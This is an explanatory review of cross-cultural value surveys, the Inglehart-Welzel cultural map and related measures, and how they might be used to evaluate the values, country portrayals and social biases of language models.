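# Do the social biases of language models follow the cultural values of nations? The models compared with cross-cultural psychology

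## National value surveys and the cultural clusters drawn from them

Cross-cultural psychology compares the attitudes, values and behaviour of people in different societies. One of its best-known findings is that nations differ in values along a few broad dimensions, and that nations with a similar religious and political history often score similarly on them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text from many nations and have users in many nations. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving these models the psychologists' questionnaires.

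In surveys from 2017 and 2018, 81% of Swedes rated homosexuality 8 or higher on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), compared with 22% of Poles, 7% of Russians and 3% of South Koreans. For abortion, the shares were 74%, 15%, 19% and 3%, according to King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023). For language models, the questions are whether they show the same differences when they answer as a Swede, a Pole, a Russian or a South Korean, which of the four their answers resemble when nobody mentions a country, and whether their prejudices about gay people, women or foreigners follow the same pattern.

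Poles are more accepting of homosexuality than Russians but slightly less accepting of abortion, so the ranking of nations depends on the question. Researchers therefore combine answers to several questions. The best-known example is the cultural map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which places each nation on two value axes.

### The surveys behind the map

The data come from the World Values Survey (WVS) and the related European Values Study. National research teams have repeated the WVS in waves since 1981. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*, interviewers meet a representative sample of each country's people face to face, asking about 250 questions. In the United Kingdom, for example, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 3,056 adults in 2022.

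Researchers merge the two projects into one file, the Integrated Values Surveys. The version used in *Cultural values*, a study of self-reported health, covers 506,268 people, usually with at least 1,000 per country in each wave. A random sample of 1,000 gives a national percentage to within about three percentage points. Each person takes part only once, so a change between waves is a difference between two different groups of people.

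The 2023 edition of the map covers 111 societies. Most of its data date from 2017 to 2022, but it uses earlier survey waves for some countries without a recent survey, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023). Neighbouring points on the map can therefore be based on interviews conducted years apart.

### Ten indicators and two axes

The map uses only a small part of the questionnaire. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* gives the wording of the ten indicators, five for each axis. Two of them, child autonomy and post-materialism, combine several answers.

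| Indicator | What people answer | Answer that raises the country's score |
|---|---|---|
| **Vertical axis: traditional versus secular-rational** | | |
| Importance of God | How important God is in their life, from 1 to 10 | Less important |
| Abortion | Whether it can be justified, from never to always | More justifiable |
| National pride | How proud they are of their nationality, in four steps | Less proud |
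| Respect for authority | Whether more of it in future would be good, bad or neither | Bad |
| Child autonomy | Which qualities children should learn at home | Independence and determination, rather than obedience and religious faith |
| **Horizontal axis: survival versus self-expression** | | |
| Happiness | How happy they are, in four steps | Happier |
| Trust | Whether most people can be trusted | They can |
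| Petitions | Whether they have signed one, might, or never would | Have signed |
| Homosexuality | Whether it can be justified, from never to always | More justifiable |
| Post-materialism | Which two of four national goals matter most | A say in government and free speech, rather than order and stable prices |

Factor analysis turns the ten answers into two scores. It looks for groups of measurements that rise and fall together, and gives each person one score per group. For example, pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry and physics, so a single score for mathematical ability can replace all three marks with little loss of information. In the same way, the procedure groups belief in God with national pride because people who report one tend to report the other. Researchers don't specify these groups in advance.

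Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, set out the recipe that current work on language models uses. It starts from individuals. The analyst first puts all ten answers on a common scale, so that a question with ten steps does not outweigh one with four. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, then finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that captures as much of the variation between people as possible, and after it a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. Next the analyst rotates the two axes together until each question counts heavily on one of them and little on the other. Two formulas stretch and shift the results to the map's customary scale:

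horizontal position = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

A country's point is the average position of its respondents, weighted to correct for groups over- or underrepresented in the sample.

The rotation changes which directions are named but leaves the pattern of points the same. Researchers name each axis by interpreting the questions that load on it, and the questions allow more than one interpretation. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the vertical axis as the role of religious doctrine in a society and the horizontal axis as people's independence from obligations to kin, although none of the five horizontal indicators is about kin. It also treats movement towards the upper right as moral progress, but the coordinates do not depend on that judgement.

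Greco and colleagues report that the map's two dimensions account for 39% of the variation between individuals in the merged survey data, so the map leaves out most of what distinguishes one respondent from another. The dimensions capture more of the variation between nations. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, recall that a 1997 analysis by Inglehart found that they covered over half of the variation across countries in more than twenty variables. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but we would expect the national figure to be higher, because averaging the answers of a thousand people cancels much of what is peculiar to each of them. Averaging also means that a correlation across nations need not hold among the individuals of any one nation. For example, happier nations may sign more petitions even if the happier people within each nation do not.

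Sweden is in the upper right corner of the map. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Sweden, the extreme country* describes Swedes as people who give God little place in daily life, accept homosexuality and abortion, and trust others. It warns Swedes against taking these values as normal, since most of the world lies elsewhere on the map.

### Who draws the zones

Coloured regions on the published map group the countries into cultural zones. World Values Survey's *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* (2020) has eight:

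- Protestant Europe, with Sweden, Norway and Denmark
- Catholic Europe, with Spain, France and Poland
- Orthodox Europe, with Russia, Bulgaria and Serbia
- Confucian, with Japan, South Korea and China
- English-speaking, with the United States, Australia and Great Britain
- Latin America, with Mexico, Colombia and Ecuador
- African-Islamic, with Egypt, Morocco and Nigeria
- West and South Asia, with India and Thailand

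The factor analysis gives each country two coordinates. The mapmakers then draw the borders of these zones using what they know of each country's religious and historical heritage, and the Institute for Futures Studies describes the maps as "manually drawn and therefore approximate". The zones have also changed between editions. The map from the sixth wave (2010 to 2014) had nine, including a Baltic one and a South Asian one, according to the medical survey *Association between culture and the preference for, and perceptions of, 11 routes*, which used that map to choose its countries. The 2020 edition has no Baltic zone and joins South Asia to West Asia. On the 2015 map, Sweden was in some respects nearer to Japan than to Switzerland, even though Sweden and Switzerland shared a zone.

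Inglehart and Welzel argue that a country's Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Islamic or Confucian heritage continues to shape its values even where few people attend services. They also point to colonial history, which links the English-speaking countries, and to decades of communist rule, which left about a third of the world's population with values both more secular and more survival-oriented than their incomes alone would predict. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, found that followers of different religions within one country differ much less in their values than countries do. The British figures from King's College London fit this. In the UK, 55% of religious people and 74% of the non-religious call homosexuality justifiable, and both shares are far above Poland's 22%.

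Inglehart and Welzel also treat the zones as given in their statistical work. They predict a country's coordinates from its income per head, the share of its workforce in industry or services, its years under communism, and a constant for its zone. The constant measures how far the zone's countries lay, in earlier surveys, from the positions predicted by the other three factors. For Protestant Europe, it adds about half a standard deviation on both axes. For the Islamic zone, they had only five countries, three of them with a history of secularising governments, so they split the samples of Nigeria and India by religion and counted the Muslim respondents in each as a further country. They would not have needed to do this if they had derived the zones from the data.

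The authors also measured how much heritage explains, and the answer differs sharply between the axes.

| Share of variation between countries explained by | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|
| Economic factors alone | 33% | 76% |
| Cultural heritage alone | 56% | 53% |
| Both together | 76% | 79% |

Heritage adds 43 points to what the economy explains on the vertical axis, but only 3 on the horizontal axis. Rich countries are disproportionately Protestant or English-speaking, so the two causes overlap and no calculation on these data can fully separate them. This matters when testing a language model, because a model whose output tracked only national wealth could still put Swedes well to the right of Russians and seem to have reproduced a difference between Protestant and Orthodox culture. Researchers also dispute whether the zones are real groups at all.

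### Hofstede, Schwartz and tightness

Much of the research on language models uses other frameworks. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede derived his from a questionnaire that the computer company IBM gave its employees. He combined theory with statistics: the index of uncertainty avoidance, for example, grew out of a question about how often people felt nervous or tense at work, as *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility* recounts. Critics object that a survey written to learn what staff thought of one company is a poor basis for describing nations. The current version has six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism versus collectivism, masculinity versus femininity (competition against care), uncertainty avoidance, long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. Four questions feed each score.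 Individualism, for instance, is

35 × (question 4 − question 1) + 35 × (question 9 − question 6) + C

where each question stands for its average answer in a country and C is a constant that the researcher may choose. Only differences between countries therefore carry meaning.

Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, studies values as goals that guide people across situations, such as security, power, achievement or self-direction. He derived seven cultural orientations from national samples made up mostly of schoolteachers and university students. They include embeddedness (respect for tradition and social order), hierarchy, egalitarianism and harmony. The WVS has since used ten short items of this type in surveys of general populations. *Machine Learning Culture* lists these items, including one in which people rate how much they resemble someone who considers it important to be rich.

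Tightness is how strict a society's norms are and how strongly it punishes people who break them. The psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues measured it in 2011 by having about 6,800 people in 33 nations, many of them students, rate statements such as that their country has clear expectations for how people should act. Respondents described their society rather than themselves, unlike in most items on the cultural map.

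All these scores are national averages, and all except tightness are based on self-reports. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family and gender questions across Europe, points out that such averages can mislead if people in different countries understand a question or use a rating scale differently.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Writers on language models use the word "bias" for three separate things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

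One is the set of values a model expresses. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether homosexuality can be justified, without mentioning a country, and the model answers 9 out of 10. That is close to what most Swedes say and far from what most Koreans say. Such answers make up the model's default position. Surveys can show which countries' answers are closest to that position, but they can't show that it is mistaken, because a national average is not the correct answer to a question of value.

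Another is how the model represents each nation's beliefs. To measure this, the researcher uses a country prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a South Korean would or to estimate what South Koreans answer. These answers can be judged for accuracy. A 9 misrepresents typical Korean opinion, and a 2 is much nearer to it. A model can represent every country on the map accurately without any change in its default position. It can also wrongly place nations closer together than surveys find them (compression) or farther apart.

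Social bias, as psychologists study it, is a systematic difference in how social groups are judged or portrayed. It includes prejudice, which is an attitude toward a group, and stereotypes, which are beliefs about a group's traits and roles. A language model can show bias even when nobody asks for its opinion, for example when it writes a story about a nurse and a surgeon or ranks job applicants who differ only in their names. The test for bias is whether the output changes when only the group is changed.

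Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured the first two separately. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Hofstede's questions in English, Chinese and Arabic without assigning a nationality, then again in English with the instruction to act as a person from the United States, China or an Arab country. They compared how each model ranked the three regions with Hofstede's ranking, on a scale where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse. Averaged over the six dimensions, GPT-3.5 scored −0.06 without a nationality and −0.39 with one, while GPT-4 scored 0.11 both times. These figures are weak evidence about present systems, because a ranking of only three regions is easily changed and both models are now several generations old. GPT-3.5's scores still show that the two measurements can differ in a single model. However, the test without a nationality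 varied the language, so its scores combine the model's default position with any effect of the language.

The three meanings can be confused in two ways. First, the homosexuality item measures both values and an attitude towards a social group, and Inglehart and Welzel describe societies at the survival end of the horizontal axis as less tolerant of foreigners, women and gay people. Some link between that axis and prejudice is therefore built into the measure, and only prejudices outside the ten indicators can provide an independent test. Second, national figures can be wrongly applied to individuals. Surveys show that 3% of South Koreans rate homosexuality at 8 or higher, but a model that assumes the corresponding attitude in every Korean user, or writes it into every Korean character, is stereotyping Koreans even though the national figure is accurate.

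## Do the clusters hold up in the human data?

The mapmakers drew the zones by hand, so the map alone can't show that religious heritage shapes values. Protestant nations might resemble one another only because most are rich. To test the zones, researchers need to either compare nations of similar wealth or measure the differences between nations with a method that ignores religious history.

### Nations of similar wealth

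Inglehart and Baker compared nations of similar wealth in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, using three waves of the WVS that covered 65 societies and 75% of the world's population. Economic structure alone predicted much of a nation's position on both axes. The share of its economy in industry correlated at 0.65 with its position on the vertical axis, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, and the share in services correlated at 0.73 with its position on the horizontal axis.

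Inglehart and Baker then used regression, which estimates the contribution of one factor while holding others constant. They included income, the make-up of the workforce, and a variable for heritage that equals 1 for historically Orthodox nations, for example, and 0 for all others. The coefficient on that variable is the average gap in values between Orthodox nations and other nations with the same income and workforce make-up. If wealth explained all the differences in values, this gap would be close to zero. They concluded that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past continues to influence a nation's values even as its economy develops.

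Later figures from Inglehart and Welzel showed that the mark of heritage is much clearer on the vertical axis than on the horizontal one. Among nations of similar wealth, heritage therefore predicts a good deal about how secular a nation is, but little about how tolerant or trusting it is.

These regressions treat each nation as a separate piece of evidence, which overstates how much evidence there is. Sweden, Norway and Denmark share a Lutheran history, but they also share closely related languages and centuries of political history. Any of these could produce the similarity that the heritage variable picks up.

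Schulz, Bahrami-Rad, Beauchamp and Henrich (2019) propose a mechanism by which religion could cause cultural differences. In their account, the medieval Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, broke up Europe's extended families. It promoted small households, weak family ties and moving away from home, which made people more individualistic, less conformist and more cooperative with strangers. They find support in 24 psychological outcomes, compared across countries, regions of Europe and individuals from different backgrounds. Protestants left the Western Church only in the sixteenth century, so the theory predicts a boundary between Orthodox Europe and the rest of Christian Europe more readily than one between Protestants and Catholics.

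### Protestants and Catholics in the same country

Inglehart and Baker found that Catholics' values mostly resemble those of their compatriots, which suggests that people do not absorb their values mainly from their own church. German Catholics were slightly more traditional than German Protestants, but closer to them than to Catholics in other countries. The same pattern held in other religiously mixed nations, including the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States, and for Hindus and Muslims in India. Inglehart and Baker's explanation is that a church helps to form a national culture, which schools and mass media then pass on to everyone, whatever their religion.

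Personal religion still matters somewhat. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, analysed WVS answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. People who shared a religion were more alike than people who did not, both within countries and across borders, according to LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*. This is compatible with the German result, because German Catholics can be closer to German Protestants than to Polish Catholics and still be a little closer to Polish Catholics than German Protestants are. Christians, Jews and Buddhists were fairly similar to non-religious people, while Hindus and Druze were very different from them.

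### A distance index borrowed from genetics

White and colleagues measured similarity with the cultural fixation index. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) had used the same index to calculate cultural distances between nations. It is adapted from an index that population geneticists use to measure how genetically different two populations are, with survey questions in place of genes and answers in place of gene variants.

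Suppose two countries of equal size answer one yes-or-no question. In country A a third of people say yes, and in country B two thirds do. Pick two people at random from the combined population, and they will disagree half the time. Pick both from the same country, and they will disagree 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of the time. The index is the share of the overall disagreement that disappears when both people come from the same country:

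index = (1/2 − 4/9) ÷ 1/2 = 1/9, or about 0.11

The index is 0 if both countries split evenly and 1 if everyone in A says no and everyone in B says yes. The same formula gives 0.62 for Sweden and South Korea, where 81% and 3% of people rate homosexuality 8 or higher, but only 0.05 for Poland and Russia, where the shares are 22% and 7%.

Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged the index over the WVS questions on values, beliefs and behaviour, using answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. People in some nations favour extreme answers whatever the question, so the researchers merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and did the same with the negative answers. This removes differences in answering style, but also real differences in how strongly people hold their views.

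The index also captures differences that don't show up in averages. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on Hofstede's individualism and are similar on most of his dimensions, but Brazilians disagree with one another much more than Turks do.

The table below groups some of the published distances by religious or linguistic heritage. The groups played no part in the calculation.

| Countries | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
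|---|---|---|
| **English-speaking:** Australia, Canada, Great Britain, New Zealand | 0.026–0.053 | 0.131–0.172 |
| **Protestant Europe:** Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland | 0.068–0.124 | 0.114–0.206 |
| **Catholic Europe:** France, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Slovenia, Spain | 0.061–0.102 | 0.122–0.181 |
| **Orthodox Europe:** Belarus, Bulgaria, Moldova, Romania, Russia, Serbia and Montenegro, Ukraine | 0.071–0.108 | 0.089–0.166 |
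| **Confucian:** Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 0.090–0.115 | 0.073–0.118 |
| **Muslim-majority Arab countries:** Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco, Yemen | 0.149–0.234 | 0.176–0.248 |

The English-speaking countries form a distinct group close to the United States, and the Arab countries are far from both reference points. The three Christian groups in Europe overlap almost completely in their distance from the United States. Sweden and Japan are equally far from the United States, at 0.115, even though Sweden, like the United States, is rich, Western and historically Protestant.

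Distances from China also only partly follow the religious labels. Vietnam, South Korea and Hong Kong are closest, but Russia comes next, ahead of Taiwan, and Estonia, Kazakhstan and Belarus are all closer to China than Japan is. The positions of these four former Soviet countries fit Inglehart and Welzel's finding that communist rule had its own effect on values.

Two countries at the same distance from a reference point can still be far from each other. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States and about equally far from China, but the distance between them is 0.261, larger than any distance from the United States in the study. Protestant and Catholic Europe may therefore still differ even though their ranges in the table overlap, because distance from the United States and China is not enough to tell them apart.

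When the researchers dropped a random half of the questions, the new distances still correlated with the originals at 0.95 for the United States and 0.87 for China, so the result does not depend on a handful of questions. The distances also predict behaviour outside the survey. People in countries culturally farther from the United States donate less blood (a correlation of −0.50) and return fewer lost wallets, and their diplomats in New York left more parking fines unpaid. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* (Chadha, Kleinbaum and Wood, 2023) reports that, among 1,328 students at an American business school, classmates rated international students as less socially competent the farther their home country was culturally from the United States. Prejudice could account for some of that, since classmates may rate a foreigner lower even when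 the foreigner behaves no differently.

Muthukrishna and colleagues also compared their distances with the dimensions psychologists usually study. Distance from the United States correlates with a nation's individualism (−0.51), Schwartz's embeddedness (0.66) and tightness (0.41). Distance from China has no clear relation to any of the three. Muthukrishna and colleagues leave open whether Americans really are unusual or Western researchers chose dimensions on which their own societies stand out. Long-term orientation, which Hofstede added to his original four dimensions, instead correlates more strongly with distance from China (−0.55) than with distance from the United States (−0.23).

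### Guessing nationality from raw answers

In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida trained a program for each pair of countries to predict which of the two a person lived in from their answers to up to 189 WVS questions. They trained it on one set of respondents and tested it on the rest. The more often it predicted correctly, the more the countries differed.

The program guessed correctly 95.5% of the time on average when one country was the United States, and 97.8% when one was China. Random guessing would score 50%. Such accuracy is possible even with fixation distances around 0.1 because many small differences add up. In the toy example above, a single answer lets you guess the person's country correctly two thirds of the time. With 25 unrelated questions of the same kind, choosing the country that most of the answers point to would be right about 96% of the time. Real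 survey answers are related to one another, so the program needs more of them. It may also rely on quirks of translation or interviewing, which would make two cultures look more different than they are.

Accuracy correlated fairly well with the fixation index, at 0.76 for comparisons with the United States and 0.63 for comparisons with China. However, the nearest neighbours came from different religious zones. New Zealand, Singapore, Poland and Peru were closest to the United States, and Hong Kong, Taiwan, Spain and Sweden were closest to China. Sweden is one of the countries farther from China on the fixation index, so its position depends heavily on the method. The study compared countries two at a time and did not sort them into groups.

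### Three clusters from moral dilemmas

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) sorted countries into groups using moral choices instead of survey answers. Visitors to its website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and decided whom it should spare, for example three elderly pedestrians or a family of passengers. From 39.6 million decisions, the researchers estimated nine preferences for each country, including sparing the young over the old, more lives over fewer and people over pets. Each preference is a difference in the probability of being spared. Worldwide, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

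For the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the researchers then applied hierarchical clustering. This procedure starts with every country as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the differences within groups. The result is a tree, and the number of clusters depends on where the analyst cuts it. Awad and colleagues describe three:

- **Western:** North America and many Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox countries of Europe. It also includes Kenya and South Africa, according to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*.
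- **Eastern:** Confucian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, together with Islamic ones such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, together with France, Hungary and the Czech Republic, as KQED's *Should self driving cars have ethics* reports.

The preference for sparing the young was much stronger in the Southern cluster than in the Eastern one. The Western cluster has smaller branches that reflect religion and language, including one of Protestant and Scandinavian countries and another of English-speaking countries. Awad and colleagues call the whole arrangement broadly consistent with the cultural map. That is fair for these branches, but the three main clusters combine Orthodox with Protestant countries and Confucian with Islamic ones, pairs that the map puts far apart.

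| Distinction on the cultural map | Distance index | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries from the rest | Clear | A branch within the Western cluster |
| Protestant from Catholic Europe | Distances overlap | Largely merged, with a Protestant branch |
| Orthodox Europe from Protestant and Catholic Europe | Distances overlap, though several Orthodox countries are closer to China | Largely merged |
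| Confucian from Islamic countries | Clear for the Arab countries | Merged |
| Latin America from Catholic Europe | Distances overlap | Mostly separate, but France and Hungary join Latin America |

The Moral Machine's respondents were volunteers with internet access, unlike the representative samples of the WVS. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, explain that this could shrink the differences between nations, because educated, well-off people tend to resemble their counterparts abroad more than their compatriots. Their example is Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and found that only three of the effects depended on how WEIRD the culture was. All the participants came from universities or from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks,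 and 39% were sampled in the United States. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the data with better measures of culture, the conclusion hardly changed. Better measures can't detect differences that are missing from the sample, but we would also see this result if most of these effects were the same everywhere.

### Variation within nations

All the fixation distances from the United States and China are below 0.3, so most disagreement about values is between people of the same country. The distance between the United States and Sweden is 0.115, so nearly nine tenths of the disagreement in their combined population would remain if you compared Americans only with Americans and Swedes only with Swedes.

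Some nations also contain large regional differences. Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated the average cultural distance between regions as 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Two regions of India are typically about as far apart as the United States and Sweden. Representing a country as a single point on the cultural map therefore leaves out much more variation for India than for the United States.

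Nations also differ far more on some subjects than others. *Religion and global cultural diversity*, an analysis of the WVS and the European Values Study, found that the importance people give to religion varies 5 to 10 times more across countries than the importance they give to family, politics or work. The vertical axis of the map includes questions about God and religious faith, the subject on which nations differ most. A map based on attitudes to family or work would probably show nations much closer together.

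### Whether a question means the same everywhere

A difference between two national averages could come from the question instead of the people. Psychologists test for this by checking measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. They distinguish three levels, each stricter than the one before:

1. **Configural invariance:** the same questions belong together in every country.
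2. **Metric invariance:** a given increase in, say, religiosity changes people's answers by the same amount in every country.
3. **Scalar invariance:** equally religious people give the same answers on average in every country.

Comparing national averages requires scalar invariance. Without it, a country could score higher on religiosity just because its people answer one of the questions more readily.

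*Dimensionality and factorial invariance of religiosity among Christians and the religiously unaffiliated* (Lemos, Gore and colleagues, 2019) tested questions about belief, the importance of God and religious practice in 26 countries with a Christian heritage. Metric invariance held in 23 of them, but only 14 reached partial scalar invariance, which requires just some of the questions to work identically. The questions passed both tests in comparisons of men with women, age groups, levels of education, and Christians with the unaffiliated. Comparisons between such groups are therefore more reliable than comparisons between countries. The study left out Muslims, Hindus, Jews and Buddhists, which also made invariance easier to reach.

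Lemos and colleagues report that when Bart Meuleman and Jaak Billiet tested three questions on religious involvement across 25 countries, Turkey did not fit. One question was how often people attend services. In Islam, attendance differs greatly between women and men, so a devout Turkish woman who seldom goes to the mosque would look less religious than she is. The map's ten indicators also include happiness, and *From happiness to meaning*, a review of positive psychology research, lists measures of well-being among the least comparable across cultures. People differ in how they use rating scales and in how much they give socially desirable answers.

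The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods raised this objection to the map itself in 2016. They tested the value dimensions for invariance and concluded that researchers could not compare them across most of the world, though comparisons within a small group of rich democracies were safer. Welzel and Inglehart replied that invariance is the wrong test. In their view, the ten answers don't need to correlate inside every country, because the index combines them by definition, much as a price index combines the prices of bread and fuel. They judge the index by whether national scores predict what they should, such as how democratic a country is. Welzel and colleagues later added that some failures of invariance are mechanical. Where nearly everyone says that God is very important, the answers hardly vary, so they can't correlate strongly with anything.

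The reply supports one use of the map. If national scores predict democracy, a political scientist can use them for that purpose even if the questions work a little differently from place to place. But rich countries also tend to be democratic, so a flawed measure that happened to track wealth would also predict democracy. Prediction also does not show that a small gap between two nations on a single question is a real difference in attitude. A large gap, such as the one between Sweden and South Korea on homosexuality, is much harder to explain by translation.

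### From nations to persons

A pattern across nations may be absent among the people within them, even if it was measured correctly. For example, if 60% of people in country A trust others and 60% have signed a petition, while both shares are 20% in country B, then trust and petition signing are perfectly correlated across the two countries. Yet within each country, people who trust others could be no more likely to have signed a petition than people who don't.

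The map's axes account for more than 70% of the variation in its ten indicators across nations, but much less across individuals. Patterns among nations can therefore mislead about individuals, as German Catholics show. Nations with a Catholic heritage tend to be more traditional than Protestant ones, but a Catholic in Hamburg usually doesn't think like a Catholic in Warsaw.

### Movement over the decades

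The two axes have been fairly stable. Inglehart and Welzel recount that the axes came from an analysis of surveys from 1990 and 1991 and reappeared in surveys from 1995 to 1998, which included 23 more countries. It is less certain that the data require two axes. Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and Welzel calculated that one might be enough. Agner Fog's 2020 review of many cross-cultural studies found that the strongest dimension runs diagonally across the map, from lower left to upper right, and follows economic development. The next strongest runs vertically and mainly separates East Asia from other regions. Neither dimension corresponds to a division between Christian denominations.

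Nations' positions on the axes also change over time. Inglehart and Baker found that economic development goes with more rational, tolerant and trusting values, but that each nation changes from its own starting point, so the old differences persist. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported in 2024 that rich Western countries had moved away from the rest of the world on tolerance and self-expression, while neighboring countries had become more alike. The fixation distances above come from surveys between 2005 and 2014, so they may understate the present gap between Western Europe and the Middle East.

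### How firm each grouping is

The English-speaking group has the best support, appearing on the map, in the fixation distances and as a branch of the Moral Machine's tree. Survey answers also clearly separate the Arab countries from Western Europe and set East Asia apart, although calling the East Asian group Confucian may overstate the role of religion, given how culturally close Russia and Estonia are to China.

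The boundary between Orthodox Europe and the rest of the continent is less certain. It appears on the map, and the history of the Western Church gives a reason to expect it, but most Orthodox countries were also communist and are poorer than their western neighbours, which could also explain the difference. Protestant and Catholic Europe are even harder to separate. Religious heritage helps predict how secular a nation is, but the fixation distances overlap, and Protestants and Catholics in the same country think much alike.

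It is therefore fairer to judge a language model against each nation's own survey answers to the same question, from about the same year, than by whether it reproduces the coloured regions of the map. A model answering as a Swede and then as a South Korean should give very different opinions of homosexuality, because the gap of 78 percentage points between the two countries is too large to plausibly be survey error. The model should not lose marks for reversing two nations that are three or four points apart, which is within sampling error, or for giving a German Catholic and a German Protestant similar views.

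It would take a harder test to show that a model has learned about religious heritage and not just wealth. The model would have to distinguish equally rich nations that differ in how religious they are, such as Sweden and the United States. Getting each nation's average right is also not enough, because most disagreement is within nations. A model that simulates a thousand Indians should give varied answers, including differences between regions.

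## Do human prejudices follow the value dimensions of nations?

Tolerance of homosexuality helps determine a nation's place on the cultural map, so the two are bound to correlate. Attitudes to immigrants, women, old people or overweight people need not follow the same pattern. Psychologists have compared each of these attitudes across nations, and the national characteristic that best predicts them varies from one attitude to another.

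### A correlation that is partly built in

A simplified case shows how much of the correlation between tolerance of gay people and the horizontal axis could be arithmetic. Suppose a score is the average of five uncorrelated answers with equal variance. Each answer still correlates with the score at 1/√5, or about 0.45, because it makes up a fifth of the score. Now suppose every pair of answers correlates at 0.5. Each answer then correlates with the score at 0.77, but with the average of the other four at only 0.63. In this example most of the correlation is real, but reporting 0.77 would overstate it. The map weights its indicators unequally, so the exact figures would differ.

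Researchers can avoid the problem by recalculating the axis without the homosexuality question, or by studying attitudes to race, immigrants, age or body weight, which no indicator covers. Sexism is a borderline case because the vertical axis includes a question about abortion, and views on abortion are related to views on women's roles. It also helps to use a national characteristic, such as tightness, that researchers measure without asking about tolerance of any group.

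### Tightness and unwanted neighbours

*Ecological and cultural factors underlying the global distribution of prejudice* (Jackson, van Egmond et al., 2019) tested whether nations with stricter norms are more prejudiced. It measured prejudice with a World Values Survey (WVS) question about which groups people would not want as neighbours, answered by 117,157 people in 25 countries, and strictness with tightness scores from Gelfand's survey. The regression controlled for national income per head, income inequality and survey wave.

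Tighter nations were more prejudiced, and tightness accounted for about 30% of the differences between countries. The link held for all six groups, but its strength varied:

| Unwanted neighbours | Rise in the odds of refusal per unit of tightness |
|---|---|
| Unmarried couples | 38% |
| People of a different religion | 20% |
| Immigrants | 18% |
| People of a different race | 13% |
| People who speak a different language | 10% |
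| Gay people | 9% |

The odds are the share of people who reject a group as neighbours divided by the share who don't. If 20% of people in one country reject immigrant neighbours, these figures imply that about 36% would in a country five units tighter. For gay neighbours, the share would rise from 20% to about 28%.

Gay people are at the bottom of the table, so attitudes to homosexuality do not drive the overall result. Unmarried couples are at the top, but that result may be partly circular, because tight societies by definition disapprove strongly of people who break their norms, and in many countries an unmarried couple breaks one. The figures for race, language and immigration are better evidence, because belonging to one of these groups does not in itself break a norm.

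Jackson and colleagues report that their results hold when they control for shared cultural heritage, but they applied that control in a separate analysis of 47 pre-industrial societies, which they grouped by language family. In their main analysis of modern nations, they controlled for neither cultural zone nor geographic location. Tightness might therefore predict prejudice partly because it differs between regions of the world, and 25 countries are too few to determine whether it does.

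They also propose that war, disease and scarcity push societies to tighten their norms, and that tight norms make people hostile to anyone who seems to disturb the social order. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. Across nations, a history of such threats predicted tightness but had no direct relation to prejudice. In an experiment with 1,049 people in Singapore, Germany, the United States and Brazil, some participants wrote about a threat to their society, such as a foreign attack, and others wrote about their breakfast. Those who wrote about the threat wanted stricter norms, by about a third of a point on a nine-point scale, but were no more prejudiced overall.

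### Stated attitudes and reaction times

Comparisons between US states avoid most translation problems. Jackson and colleagues analysed 11,577 Americans' answers about whether they would object to a relative marrying someone Black, Jewish, Hispanic or Asian, and whether they supported gay marriage. Tightness accounted for 64% of the differences between states, with income, political conservatism and residential mobility held constant. Conservatism predicted prejudice on its own, but not once tightness was in the model.

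People may hide their prejudices in a survey, so the researchers also used the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and pictures with two keys as fast as they can. For example, one key might stand for both "gay people" and "bad", and later for both "gay people" and "good". If someone is faster with the first pairing, the researchers count the difference in speed as an implicit bias. About a million American volunteers took the test on sexuality, and another million took the test on race.

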